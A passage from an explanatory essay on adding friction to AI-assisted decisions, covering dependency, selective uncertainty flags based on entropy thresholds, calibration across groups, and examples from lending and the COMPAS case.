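Using AI less can still be a reasonable goal. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance from dependency, in which people habitually hand over work they could do themselves and may lose the ability to do it. Dependency can develop even if the AI is always right. They consider it a small loss if calculators make people slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models can take over reasoning, writing and judgment, and are less reliable at these than calculators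 are at arithmetic.

A trainee doctor might therefore benefit from friction that makes their answers slightly worse during training. Researchers would have to test the trainee later without AI, because neither accuracy during training nor a drop in AI use would show whether the trainee had learned more.

### Interrupting only the doubtful cases

If friction helps when the AI is likely to be wrong and does harm when it is likely to be right, it makes sense to use friction selectively. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this, and the extra click that Collins and colleagues tested is one example.

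Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions and 950 are right. It marks 100 as doubtful, and 40 of these are wrong, along with 10 of the other 900. With the values from the meal experiment, adding friction to every suggestion would reduce the number of right answers by 38. Adding it to only the 100 doubtful suggestions would gain about 7.6 right answers and lose 3, a net gain of nearly five. But if the AI marked 100 suggestions at random, only about five would be wrong, and adding friction to them would reduce the number of right answers by about four. Whether selective friction helps therefore depends on how well the AI can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

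Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine a version in which people always see the AI's prediction, with a yellow flag when the AI is uncertain. They measure uncertainty with entropy. If the AI gives one of two outcomes a probability of *q*, the entropy is:

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy of the AI's prediction is 0 when the AI is certain and 1 when it gives both outcomes equal probability. The designer chooses a threshold above which a flag appears. For example, a threshold of about 0.74 flags predictions in which the AI is less than 79% confident.

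Such a threshold makes sense only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that about 79% of the predictions to which it assigns a 79% probability are right. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated for the whole population but not for particular groups. In lending, past discrimination can leave some groups with incomplete credit histories, so their applications may be flagged more often.

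A flag can also make a decision worse. If the AI predicts that someone will repay a loan but flags the prediction as uncertain, the lender may refuse the loan out of caution or prejudice. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides either do no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. They still prefer flagging uncertain predictions to hiding them, because hiding a prediction discards information and sends some applicants through a slower and less consistent process. They also argue that flags are easier to justify under UK discrimination law.

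Flags are harder to design for chatbots. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, current language models can't reliably express how uncertain they are. A confidently wrong answer would appear without a flag, and users might take the missing flag as a sign that the answer was safe. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that errors in confidence scores could worsen both overuse and underuse of AI.

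One commenter under Hullman's post asked why software that can recognise misinformation would show people the article at all. Similarly, an AI that could identify its wrong answers could correct them. Selective friction is useful when the AI can detect that an answer is doubtful but can't work out the right one, and the user might be able to. On social media, fact-checkers can examine a popular story once and flag it for everyone, but a chatbot writes new answers for each user, so nobody has checked them in advance.

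The system also needs information about the user's skill, but averages can be misleading. In the meal experiment, people without AI were right 42% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time. A system that compared these averages would never interrupt anyone. But the same people were right on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong, which is where their judgment was worth having. To find such cases, a system would need to record how the user and the AI do on the same questions, using many more than the five per topic in the quiz by Collins and colleagues.

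Designers can apply friction selectively without measuring uncertainty. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a position paper, proposes requiring friction for high-stakes judgments in areas such as healthcare and the courts, and prohibiting it for simple lookups and for urgent situations in which people have no time to intervene. This rule is easier to apply, but the study of psychiatric risk suggests that people can't always spot the AI's mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In Engage-to-Unlock, the design by Su and colleagues, what the user has written determines when the friction ends. This doesn't require detecting the AI's mistakes, but it also can't concentrate the friction on the cases where the AI is wrong.

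Flags must be rare enough that people keep noticing them, and people need the knowledge to act on them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, if the scores came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings would make judges much more sceptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate the tool and may already have anchored on the score.

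Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether selective friction improves decisions. They call for studies of whether flags lead people to override predictions more often for some groups than for others. If such a study also recorded which predictions were right, it could measure *w* and *r* separately for flagged and unflagged cases, and designers would no longer have to take these values from an experiment about food.
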